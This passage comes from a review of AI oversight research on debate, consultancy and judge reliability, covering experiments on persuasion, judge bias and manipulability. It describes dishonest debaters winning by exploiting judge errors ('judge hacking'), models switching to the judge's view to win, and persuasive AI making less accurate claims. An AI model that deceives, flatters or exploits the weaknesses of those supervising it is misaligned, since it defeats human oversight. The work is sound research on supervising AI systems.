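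Informed votes take much more time than ordinary ones, so it would be hard to collect 12,000 of them in seven weeks. A faster approach would be to collect ordinary votes for most answers and informed votes for a random sample, then measure how often the information changes the result. This would be especially useful before training an agent on the ordinary votes, because an agent that wins votes with irrelevant citations will learn to add more of them.

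## Persuasive arguments and correct arguments

An agent trained on people's votes may learn to argue better for true claims, or it may learn to defend any claim it has made. In either case, its survival rate, the share of accepted claims that the judge still accepts after a reply, rises. To tell which has happened, an evaluator must find out which claims were true and measure survival separately for true and false claims.

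### Two agents, one judge

Suppose an agent makes 100 true claims and 100 false ones, each with some evidence. The judge accepts 80 of the true claims and 60 of the false ones. It is therefore right about 80 true claims and 40 false ones, an accuracy of 60%. A refuter then argues against every accepted claim, and the judge decides again. The table gives invented results for two agents that start from these verdicts.

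| | Before the reply | Agent A, after the reply | Agent B, after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted, out of 100 | 80 | 70 | 78 |
| False claims accepted, out of 100 | 60 | 20 | 55 |
| Survival rate, all claims | | 64% | 95% |
| Survival rate, true claims | | 87.5% | 97.5% |
| Survival rate, false claims | | 33% | 92% |
| Judge accuracy | 60% | 75% | 61.5% |

B's evidence has a much higher overall survival rate than A's, but B's false claims survive almost as often as its true ones, so the judge ends up hardly better informed than before. With A, the refuter talks the judge out of ten true claims and forty false ones, so the judge ends up more accurate.

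How much the judge learns from a claim's survival depends on the ratio of the survival rate for true claims to the rate for false ones. Before the reply, the odds that an accepted claim is true are 80 to 60, or about 1.3 to 1. For A, survival multiplies these odds by 87.5/33.3, or about 2.6, to give 3.5 to 1. For B, it multiplies them by 97.5/91.7, or about 1.06, to give 1.4 to 1. If an agent's true and false claims survived equally often, the ratio would be 1, and the judge would learn nothing from survival, even if 99% of claims survived.

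The overall survival rate also depends on the mix of true and false claims. If A made 180 true claims and 20 false ones, and the judge and refuter performed as before, its overall rate would rise from 64% to 83%, even though its separate rates for true and false claims would not change.

To measure both rates, experimenters have to know the right answers and test agents that defend wrong ones. The sepsis experiment provides only the rate for the treatment labelled right, because the agents in the confuser test never defended the other one. The reading-comprehension tests by Perez and colleagues come closer to measuring both. On the RACE exam, when people could also read the sentences chosen for the rival answers, right answers lost about 4% of their support and wrong answers about 69%. This pattern resembles agent A's, although the figures come from comparing conditions, not from following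 individual verdicts.

### Short debates and hidden texts

The language models used in the experiments of 2022 to 2024 are outdated, but later researchers still use the experiments' designs. Several of the experiments drew on QuALITY, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about long passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried debates with one turn per side and then with two, and neither helped people answer the questions. Carro and colleagues describe these as short debates without full access to the information.

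In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people debate about stories that the judges could not read. These debates helped the judges more than consultancy, in which a single agent argues unopposed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same researchers found no benefit when they used language models as debaters.

Khan and colleagues did get a benefit from language models a few months later. Their debaters argued over science-fiction stories for three rounds, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. Debates and consultancies were each limited to 900 words in total, so that judges couldn't favour one procedure because it gave them more to read.

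| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

When human judges got a debate wrong, it was most often because the debater with the right answer had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Weak arguments for the right answer had also been a frequent problem in Michael and colleagues' debates.

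### Do more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate?

If future agents are more persuasive, judges might become either more or less accurate. Khan and colleagues tested this by ranking debaters on persuasiveness, without using the right answers, and then checking how accurate judges were with each debater.

They needed debaters of different strengths, so they took four language models and varied how much effort went into each argument. In one method, called best-of-N, the debater writes several versions of an argument, and a second model picks the one it rates as most likely to persuade the judge. Like the judge, the second model hasn't seen the story. In the other, a model criticises a draft and the debater revises it. These variations produced twenty debaters.

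The debaters then played a tournament in which each one faced different opponents. In every match, the two debaters argued a set of questions and then swapped sides, so neither could gain from having the easier answers to defend. The researchers turned the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. The chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning. This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, and the ratings depend only on what the judge preferred.

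Finally, each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 new questions, so that both sides were equally skilled. Otherwise, a strong debater with the wrong answer might beat a weak one with the right answer, and judge accuracy would reflect the difference in skill. When skill is equal, accuracy measures how much easier the right answer is to defend.

Judges were more accurate with the more highly rated debaters. The researchers also calculated separate ratings for each debater when it argued for the right answer and when it argued for the wrong one. The rating for right answers was higher, and the gap widened as debaters became more persuasive overall. The same pattern held with judges from other model families, whose preferences were not used to select the arguments.

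In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Arithmetic explains some of this. If a consultant defends right and wrong answers equally often, and convinces the judge of 90% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, the judge is right in (90 + 50)/2 = 70% of cases. If greater skill raises those figures to 95% and 85%, the judge is right in only (95 + 15)/2 = 55%. A consultant that always succeeded would reduce the judge's accuracy to 50%. This can't happen in a debate between copies, because both sides gain the same persuasiveness.

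Khan and colleagues also found that selecting the most persuasive arguments helped consultants more when they argued for wrong answers than for right ones. They suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at arguing for right answers, so they had more room to improve on wrong ones.

The debate result is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate persuasiveness. The underlying language model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, and a better model may also be better at finding the relevant passage. The models had been trained to be honest, and the researchers say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive ones. They also expect that, without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

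### When the judge can see everything

In these experiments, a debater could help the judge just by finding the right passage. But for many questions that people want to supervise, such as whether a computer program works, the judge can see all the material and still can't tell whether the answer is right.

In 2024, Kenton and others tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller than in the hidden-text experiments, and its effects were weak or absent where the judge could see the relevant information. Carro and colleagues point out that debate also didn't consistently beat judges who answered the question directly. That is a harder test than beating consultancy, because a consultant that defends the wrong answer half the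 time can leave a judge worse off than no help. A procedure can therefore beat consultancy without helping the judge.

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic then says whether it agrees and why, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The comparison condition has no critic. No model has to defend an answer it rates as wrong, which avoids the problem with consultancy just described. The problems were 976 competitive-programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A computer could check every solution.

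The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the verdicts "right" and "wrong". For each verdict, it combines the share of solutions deserving that verdict that received it with the share of solutions given that verdict that deserved it, then averages the two scores. If 70% of solutions were right, a judge that approved everything would have an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 41%.

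For the judges' correct verdicts, the last column of the table shows how often the judge had checked the solution itself instead of summarising what it had been told.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked for itself: without critic, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
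| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw only the solution. In the other two, the critic was no better, leading by 0.7 points in one pair and trailing slightly in the other. The judges in those two pairs also checked less for themselves after hearing the critic. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic knows something the judge doesn't and the judge treats the critic's objection as a claim to check. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it covered only five pairs and both conditions failed in the same two. Giving the judge a simpler instruction also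 halved the first gain, to 7.3 points.

Where the critic helped, it mainly reduced wrong approvals, as the refuter did against agent A. Judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected right ones about as often as before. This is the more valuable kind of improvement if the verdicts are used as rewards, because approving a wrong answer teaches the agent that bad reasoning works. One-sided argument made judges more likely to agree with the proposer in general. Two independent consultants did no better than one, so the benefit on the programming tasks doesn't seem to come from the extra computing power.

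The critic's first statement accounted for the whole gain. In the successful pairs, adding rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. For tasks like these, testing evidence against one good objection may therefore be as informative as testing it in a long exchange.

In the successful pairs, the judges' scores ended up within three points of the critic's own, so the critic's opinion alone would do almost as well. The judge may still be needed because people may not be able to trust the critic, but this experiment didn't test that. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and it mostly erred by approving wrong solutions. Testing a critic that deliberately attacked right solutions would show whether the judges' checking protects those solutions.

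Debate can also help human judges when no text is hidden. In their 2026 experiment on unfamiliar technologies, Carro and colleagues found that debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, including people who began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy did not change significantly with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

### Why the incentive to win is not enough

The results so far vary widely, even though each side was trying to win in most of these debates. Chen and colleagues offer an explanation from game theory. They treat competitive debate as "cheap talk", a game in which players can say anything without penalty and care only about how the listener responds.

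Suppose the judge ignores both debaters and relies on what it already knows. Neither debater can then gain by saying anything informative, and if neither does, the judge loses nothing by ignoring them. No one has a reason to change, so this is an equilibrium. The rules allow it, though it may not be what happens. If R₀ is the judge's lowest possible error rate without the debate, and V is the error rate in the worst equilibrium when the judge reasons perfectly, then V = R₀.

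This is compatible with Khan and colleagues' results, because a debate can also settle into an equilibrium where the arguments are informative, though the incentive to win doesn't guarantee it. A judge that reasons imperfectly can even do worse with the debate than without it. In Chen and colleagues' tests on finding errors in language-model answers, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone in four of six model pairs.

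Verified evidence probably makes the bad equilibrium less likely. A debater can assert anything about a story, but it can produce a verified quotation only if the words are in the text, so the judge has a reason to pay attention even to a debater it distrusts. Debaters were likewise unable to make up the pixels in the 2018 experiment or the measurements in the sepsis game.

Chen and colleagues also prove that, in their model, collaborative debate can't do worse than competitive debate. The proof assumes that both agents really aim to reduce the judge's uncertainty. This may be reasonable for two well-behaved models that make different mistakes, but not for an agent that might be deceiving its supervisors, because the supervision is supposed to establish whether the agent is being honest.

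### Defending what one believes

The case for debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Most experiments test this by making one agent defend the wrong answer. But a person who defends a false claim in good faith isn't lying, and may argue for it very well. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore tested whether language models argue better for what they believe.

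The researchers began with 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. To find out what a model believed, they asked it each question five times, took the most common answer, and then asked again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models gave consistent answers. The models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then debated one another on both sides of these questions, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

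All four models had higher Elo ratings when they defended their own belief, and as consultants they also won more often when they did so. The researchers take this as support for the premise, since a debater who doesn't believe its own case is at a disadvantage.

They then asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides of the same question. Without knowing which side the debater believed, GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the debater's own belief as clearer and more relevant. This was true for all four debaters. Those arguments also generally cited more evidence and attacked the other side more.

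So the arguments that looked better won less often. Carro and colleagues suggest this may be because lying takes more effort and leads to more elaborate accounts, as it can in people, but they doubt that this applies to AI systems. Another possibility is that a debater with the less plausible side has to work harder, but the judge still rejects its conclusion.

The judge's own opinion could explain much of the result. The judge picked the same side of a question regardless of who was arguing in 78% of consultancies and about 85% of debates. It comes from the same company as one of the debaters, and the debaters often ranked moral rules in the same way. If the judge shared their views, a model would win more often when defending its own belief, even if it argued equally well for both sides. To test whether sincerity also helps, the experiment could compare debaters who hold opposite beliefs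 but defend the same side of the same question. If sincerity helps, the debater who believes that side should do better.

Even if sincerity helps an agent defend a claim, it helps whether or not the claim is true. An agent that mistakenly believes a high dose of vasopressors is best would have the same advantage in defending it. The premise would then protect people against an agent that knows the answer and conceals it, but not against one that is sincerely wrong.

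When models could choose a side, they often abandoned their own belief and defended the judge's if the researchers had described the judge as holding the opposite view. They rarely did so without that description. An agent trying to persuade may therefore give up the advantage of arguing sincerely, because agreeing with the judge seems a safer way to win.

This study couldn't measure judge accuracy because its questions have no agreed answers. The other debate experiments described here did, by comparing verdicts with known answers. The quality ratings are still a warning to evaluators, because someone who graded evidence by its clarity, relevance and number of examples would have given higher marks to the arguments that the models didn't believe.

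### Persuading people

Research on persuasion usually measures whether people change their minds, and only some of it measures whether they were right to. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measures whether they were right to, in what is effectively a consultancy with human judges.

In their first experiment, 123 students answered thirty questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. On the last question, the model always argued against the student's own answer, so it defended the true answer only when the student had been wrong. Students adopted its answer 76% of the time when it was true and 82% of the time when it was false. Their accuracy on this question was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards.

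The difference between 76% and 82% is not statistically significant, and with about sixty students on each side, true answers could still have had an advantage of several points. The researchers also chose the question on which each student was least confident, which made everyone easy to persuade. Across their four experiments, the truth had an advantage only when people began very confident in their own answer. Still, these students resemble the judge who has heard agent B, because an argument's success in convincing them is almost no evidence that it was correct.

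A track record could help people discount a bad adviser. When people were told the right answer after each conversation, they accepted a consistently accurate assistant's advice 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one's 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they accepted the accurate assistant's advice 38% of the time and the inaccurate one's 48% of the time. People who ask an assistant about something they can't check are in the same position as those who got no feedback, unless an opponent points out the errors.

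Political persuasion requires another kind of measurement, because political issues often have no correct opinion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) checked the factual claims that language models made in political conversations, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of nineteen models, and rated their agreement with a position before and after. The researchers used a language model and professional fact-checkers to evaluate 466,769 claims.

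Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It shifted opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be persuasive. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so people were persuaded by how much evidence there appeared to be, even as its quality declined. A model that has to produce twenty-five facts in a conversation may run out of ones it can state reliably, though the correlation alone doesn't establish that.

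One of these methods closely resembles the best-of-N selection that Khan and colleagues used. At each turn, the model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind the most. Selecting for persuasiveness made judges more accurate in debates about stories, but it was associated with less accurate claims in political conversations. The most obvious difference is that the political conversations had no opponent and no program to verify quotations, so a false statement could make a reply less persuasive only if the person noticed it. The measures also differed, since the debate study scored final verdicts and the political study scored individual claims. A direct test would add an opponent to half of the political conversations and check whether the most persuasive replies were still the less accurate ones.

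Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled people. Their main outcomes were changes in political attitudes and donations to charity, which show who is more persuasive but not who is right. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters shifted people's attitudes by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

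The debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. This reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers also limited the AI to human writing speed and reply length. Without that limit, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

If an agent can make five times as many points as the person refuting it, many of its claims will survive because the person had no time to answer them. Khan and colleagues gave both sides the same number of words. A test with human refuters needs to do at least that, and also give the person enough time to look up the agent's sources, since finding an objection takes longer than typing it.

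## How reliable the judge is

All the measures described so far depend on a judge's verdicts, which may reflect the judge's errors rather than the strength of the evidence or the reply. A judge may drop a claim because it does so whenever anyone objects, or keep a claim because it missed the point of the reply.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and others, 2024) examines twelve debates about logical deductions in which the strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, chose the wrong answer. In eleven of them, the judge made a logical error of its own. The debater with the right answer had often identified the flaw in the other side's argument, so a better refuter would not have helped much. In twelve other wrong verdicts, on questions about common misconceptions, the judge made only one such error. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won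 by choosing a reading that favored its answer.

Human judges make other mistakes. In 25% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge had ended the debate after a single round. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. Rhetoric or style misled the judge in only 8%.

### Controls for judge error

An experimenter can find out how much of a result is due to the judge by changing something that shouldn't affect the verdict and seeing whether it does. Other controls keep the judge's weaknesses from favouring one side, or separate the effect of those weaknesses from the effect of the arguments.

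| Control | What the experimenter does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Asks the same question again in the same words | To measure random variation |
| Neutral reconsideration | Asks the judge to look again, without giving an argument | To find out whether being asked again is enough to change the verdict |
| Swapped order | Shows the same arguments in the opposite order | To detect a preference for the first or last argument |
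| Equal length | Gives both sides the same number of words | To prevent either side from winning by volume |
| Prior belief | Records the judge's answer before any argument | To separate what the judge learned from what it already thought |
| Independent target | Chooses which side a challenge supports without regard to the first verdict | To separate movement towards a side from a general tendency to change |

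The sepsis judge always passes the repetition and order tests because it is a fixed network that ignores the order of the measurements, whereas language models and people may fail both. The sepsis judge can still give an unusual set of measurements the same wrong score every time.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave three small language models 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. A consistent judge would prefer the same answer each time, or call a tie each time. Llama-3-8B was inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. Much stronger models, including GPT-5, were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult pairs, in which a single model had written both answers and their quality was similar. People were inconsistent on about a third of the difficult pairs.

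These rates include random variation as well as the effect of order, so an experimenter should also repeat the question in each order. If a judge changes 10% of its verdicts when the order stays the same and 25% when the order changes, only the extra 15 percentage points suggest an effect of order.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always prefers the longer answer will pass the order test perfectly. Still, more consistent judges are often more accurate. Across thirteen models, Feng and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.80 between consistency and performance on a test that pairs correct answers with wrong but superficially appealing ones.

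Many experimenters show every debate in both orders and average the results. This is fair to both sides but can hide a serious bias in the judge. Carro and colleagues used Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, as one of the judges in their 2026 experiments. It was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. The average, 47.5%, looks like guessing, but the model chose whichever argument came first about 70% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B had a similar preference, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not.

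Equal word limits are easy to impose, and Carro and colleagues allowed each debater 100 words per turn. But a limit can handicap the refuter, because correcting a one-sentence false claim may take five sentences. A limit also doesn't show whether the judge favors longer arguments. To test that, an experimenter could pad one side's argument with words that add no information and check whether the verdict changes.

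### Challenging a verdict the judge has already given

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) combined several of these controls. For each of 100 prompts from two standard chatbot tests, they asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini which of two answers was better, producing 200 first verdicts. Both models date from 2024, so newer judges may behave differently.

Two of the 200 verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the question, and none changed when they neutrally asked the judges to reconsider. This stability isn't surprising, since the researchers ran the models at the setting that minimises randomness.

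They then challenged the verdicts by questioning them without adding any information ("doubt"), saying that experts disagreed with them ("authority"), or giving reasons to prefer one of the answers ("evidence"). In the first version of the test, every challenge supported the answer that the judge had rejected. The judges changed 49% of their verdicts overall, and 74% after "authority" challenges.

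A good judge might change its verdict after an evidence challenge, but challenges that express doubt or cite unnamed experts give it no specific information about the two answers. The 74% therefore mostly reflects a weakness in the judges. The changes also did little to correct errors. On the 86 prompts where the researchers knew which answer people preferred, the judges changed 54% of the verdicts that had disagreed with people and 45% of those that had agreed. Since about two-thirds of the first verdicts agreed with people, 64% of the changes were away from the answer people preferred.

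This version has only two answers, so a judge that changes its verdict always switches to the answer the challenge supports. The result therefore can't show whether the judge follows the challenge or abandons its verdict when questioned. In a second version, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer each challenge would support without regard to the judge's first verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, and 31.7% when the challenge appealed to authority.

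Some of this drop is expected, because with independent targets about half the challenges support the answer the judge has already chosen. A judge that simply followed the challenges would keep those verdicts, so its rate of changed verdicts would fall from 49% to about 24%. All its changes would be towards the target, raising the share of verdicts favouring the target by about 24 points. But the judges showed no net movement towards the target, choosing it 51.3% of the time after the neutral request and 49.4% after a challenge.

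If the neutral request again changed no verdicts, these figures imply that about 8.8% of all verdicts moved towards the target and 10.6% moved away from it. The judges were therefore at least as likely to abandon an answer when the challenge supported it (about 21% of such verdicts) as when the challenge opposed it (about 18%).

The wording may explain this strange result. If a judge has chosen answer A and is then told that experts disagree and prefer A, the message is contradictory. The judge may respond to the disagreement and ignore the experts' stated preference.

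Independent targets don't explain the whole drop, however. The judges changed 18% of the verdicts that a challenge opposed, but would have changed 49% if they had reacted to opposing challenges as they did in the first version. Something else about the two versions must have differed, perhaps the wording. The judges' initial verdicts also differed, agreeing with people 67% of the time in one version and 63.7% in the other. Comparing 49% with 19.4% therefore doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the choice of target.

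Dutta and Moharir combine both kinds of weakness in an Evaluation Robustness Score,

1 − (0.5 × share of verdicts changed + 0.5 × net movement towards the target),

where any net movement away from the target counts as zero. The judges scored 0.51 in the first version, where the same changes counted in both terms, and 0.903 in the second. The second score sounds reassuring, but a judge that reversed every verdict regardless of the target would still score about 0.5. Reporting the two components separately is more informative.

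The researchers also challenged 59 verdicts three times in a row. The share that differed from the first verdict was 10.2% after the doubt challenge, 39.0% after the authority challenge and 18.6% after the evidence challenge. Stopping after the second challenge would have given a survival rate of 61%, compared with 81% after the third.

The judges' stated confidence didn't help identify which verdicts would change when challenged, because it was always at least 70 out of 100. Disagreement between the two models was more useful. In the first version, challenges changed 43% of verdicts where the models had initially agreed and 75% of those where they had disagreed.

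Anyone measuring a survival rate can apply the same idea by adding an empty refutation, which has the length and confident tone of a real one but no relevant content. If the judge drops 40% of claims after real refutations and 20% after empty ones, about half of the apparent effect is unrelated to the refutations' content. Dutta and Moharir also suggest requiring the judge to identify a substantive error in its first verdict before changing it. An evaluator could then check whether the error was real.

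### Human judges with prior beliefs

An argument that fits a person's existing opinion starts with an advantage, so Carro and colleagues asked participants which of two statements about an unfamiliar technology was correct before and after they heard arguments. They collected 507 human judgments in five experiments, and each person judged one case. Claude Opus 4.5 argued in both the debates and the consultancies.

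Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and did not rise with consultancy. Only the change with debate is statistically significant, but this doesn't establish that the two procedures differ. The table shows how many people each percentage is based on.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 | 41 |
| Right after | 53 | 39 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
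| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |

The difference in final accuracy, about nine percentage points, is not significant (p ≈ 0.29 by Fisher's exact test). Comparing the change in accuracy gives a stronger result (p ≈ 0.04 before correcting for multiple comparisons), but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve. The procedures also differed in that people read a finished debate but questioned the consultant themselves. The experiment therefore suggests that debate is better than consultancy but doesn't firmly establish it.

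Debate's advantage may come mainly from having an opponent, who can keep people who are already right from being persuaded of the wrong answer. Consultancy and debate corrected people who were initially wrong at similar rates, 41% and 35%. But 44% of those who were initially right abandoned their answer after consultancy, compared with 11% after debate.

Confidence rose in both groups, but it rose more after consultancy, from 57 to 73 out of 100, even though accuracy did not improve. After debates, confidence helped identify correct answers. In a larger group that included people from the deliberation experiments, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75.0% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85. Only 27.6% of answers were given with that much confidence.

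Carro and colleagues also tested whether people had learned something about the subject or only which statement to pick. They held a debate about one statement and then asked about a different one on the same topic. For example, someone who learned that supersonic airliners existed from a debate about American policy in the 1970s should find it easier to answer a question about a crash in 2000. Accuracy on the second question was 58.4%, nearly the same as in the main debate experiment. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so people may have done no better than guessing.

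Rahman and colleagues used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people have stronger opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus, and had each person judge whether several specific claims were true or false. This produced 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy | Lead of debate afterwards |
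|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points (p < 0.01) |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points (p < 0.01) |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Debate's lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges, at 15.2 points, because consultancy made them less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate. This difference between the groups is uncertain, since a test of whether the benefit of debate depended on people's beliefs gave p = 0.13.

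The two groups also started with similar accuracy, so general opinions about COVID-19 poorly predicted who would be right about a particular claim. For example, a person can correctly believe that masks help and still be wrong about how cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

This experiment also found that debate did better than consultancy because judges abandoned fewer correct answers. Mainstream judges went from wrong to right in about 15.5% of sessions under either procedure. They went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates. Mainstream judges did worst when they started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, with only 39.5% keeping their answer.

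Debate also made people's confidence more realistic than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25, which is better than people scored after consultancy.

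### Language models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same questions to language models. In some runs, they gave the model no instructions about what to believe. In others, they told it to hold a true or false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. The table shows accuracy before and after debate.

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned a true belief | Assigned a false belief |
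|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after both procedures. The decline was significant after consultancy (from 84.4% to 76.6%, p = 0.041) but not after debate (p = 0.068), and its final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

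For GPT-5.2, debate corrected nearly every error among judges assigned a true belief but made those assigned a false belief even less accurate. These effects almost cancelled out, so average accuracy rose by only one point even though both groups had moved towards their assigned beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved in both groups, so this pattern doesn't hold for all language models.

The instructions may have caused some of this. They told the model to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons to. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction, which a person who really held the belief would not have received.

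According to the study's title, humans correct their judgments through debate but weaker AI models do not. This refers to improvement, not final accuracy. With no assigned belief, all five models in the table were more accurate before the debate than people were after it, probably because the facts were in their training data. A judge that already knows the answer can gain little from a debate and may become less accurate. These results therefore give little indication of how the models would judge questions they couldn't answer alone, which are the ones people want to use debate for.

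Rahman and colleagues also used language models as judges, giving GPT-4o the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other characteristics of each human participant. With these personas, GPT-4o judged 78.5% of debates correctly when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

In consultancies, giving the model judge a persona raised its agreement with the person described from 52.2% to 64.7%. Personas did not increase agreement after debates, where it was 66.1% with a persona and 67.9% without one. Two judges with the accuracies reported for people and the persona model would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. Even with a persona, the model disagreed with its human counterpart in about a third of cases under either procedure, so it is a poor substitute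 for asking people what they prefer.

### Panels of judges

One response to an unreliable judge is to use several and take the majority verdict. The classic argument for this, which Condorcet published in 1785, assumes that the judges make independent errors. If each judge is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. If all the judges make the same errors, adding more of them doesn't improve accuracy. If each is right 45% of the time, a majority of seven independent judges is right only 39% of the time.

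Shared errors are especially dangerous when a debater is looking for them. Kovařík and Carey warned in 2019 that a debater might find a "bug" in a human judge. As Carro and colleagues describe it, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic judge errors could allow dishonest debaters to win, and argues that diverse juries may reduce this risk. An argument that exploits one judge's weakness wins only one vote if the other judges don't share that weakness, but it could win all seven votes from a jury of seven copies of the same model.

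Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of panel. For the human panels, they formed 72 groups of three from participants who had judged the same debate separately, then counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The gain after the debate was significant with both methods, but the weighted vote was then right in only two more groups than the simple majority, so the study offers little reason to prefer it.

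Voting also contributed less than the 19-point gain suggests. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, individuals were right about 48% of the time before the debate and 59% after it. The groups finished a few points higher than individuals but started about five points lower, because a majority vote reduces accuracy when most people are slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Some of the gain therefore comes from this low starting point.

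Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% afterwards, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In mixed groups of one person and two language models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Discussion between copies of the same model sometimes reduced accuracy. Panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges with different assigned beliefs fell from 49.0% to 44.0% accuracy when they had to reach a consensus. The judges tended to follow the majority. Without a consensus requirement, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. With the requirement, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. A lone judge with the right answer was no more likely to keep its answer than one with the wrong answer, and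 may have been less likely to.

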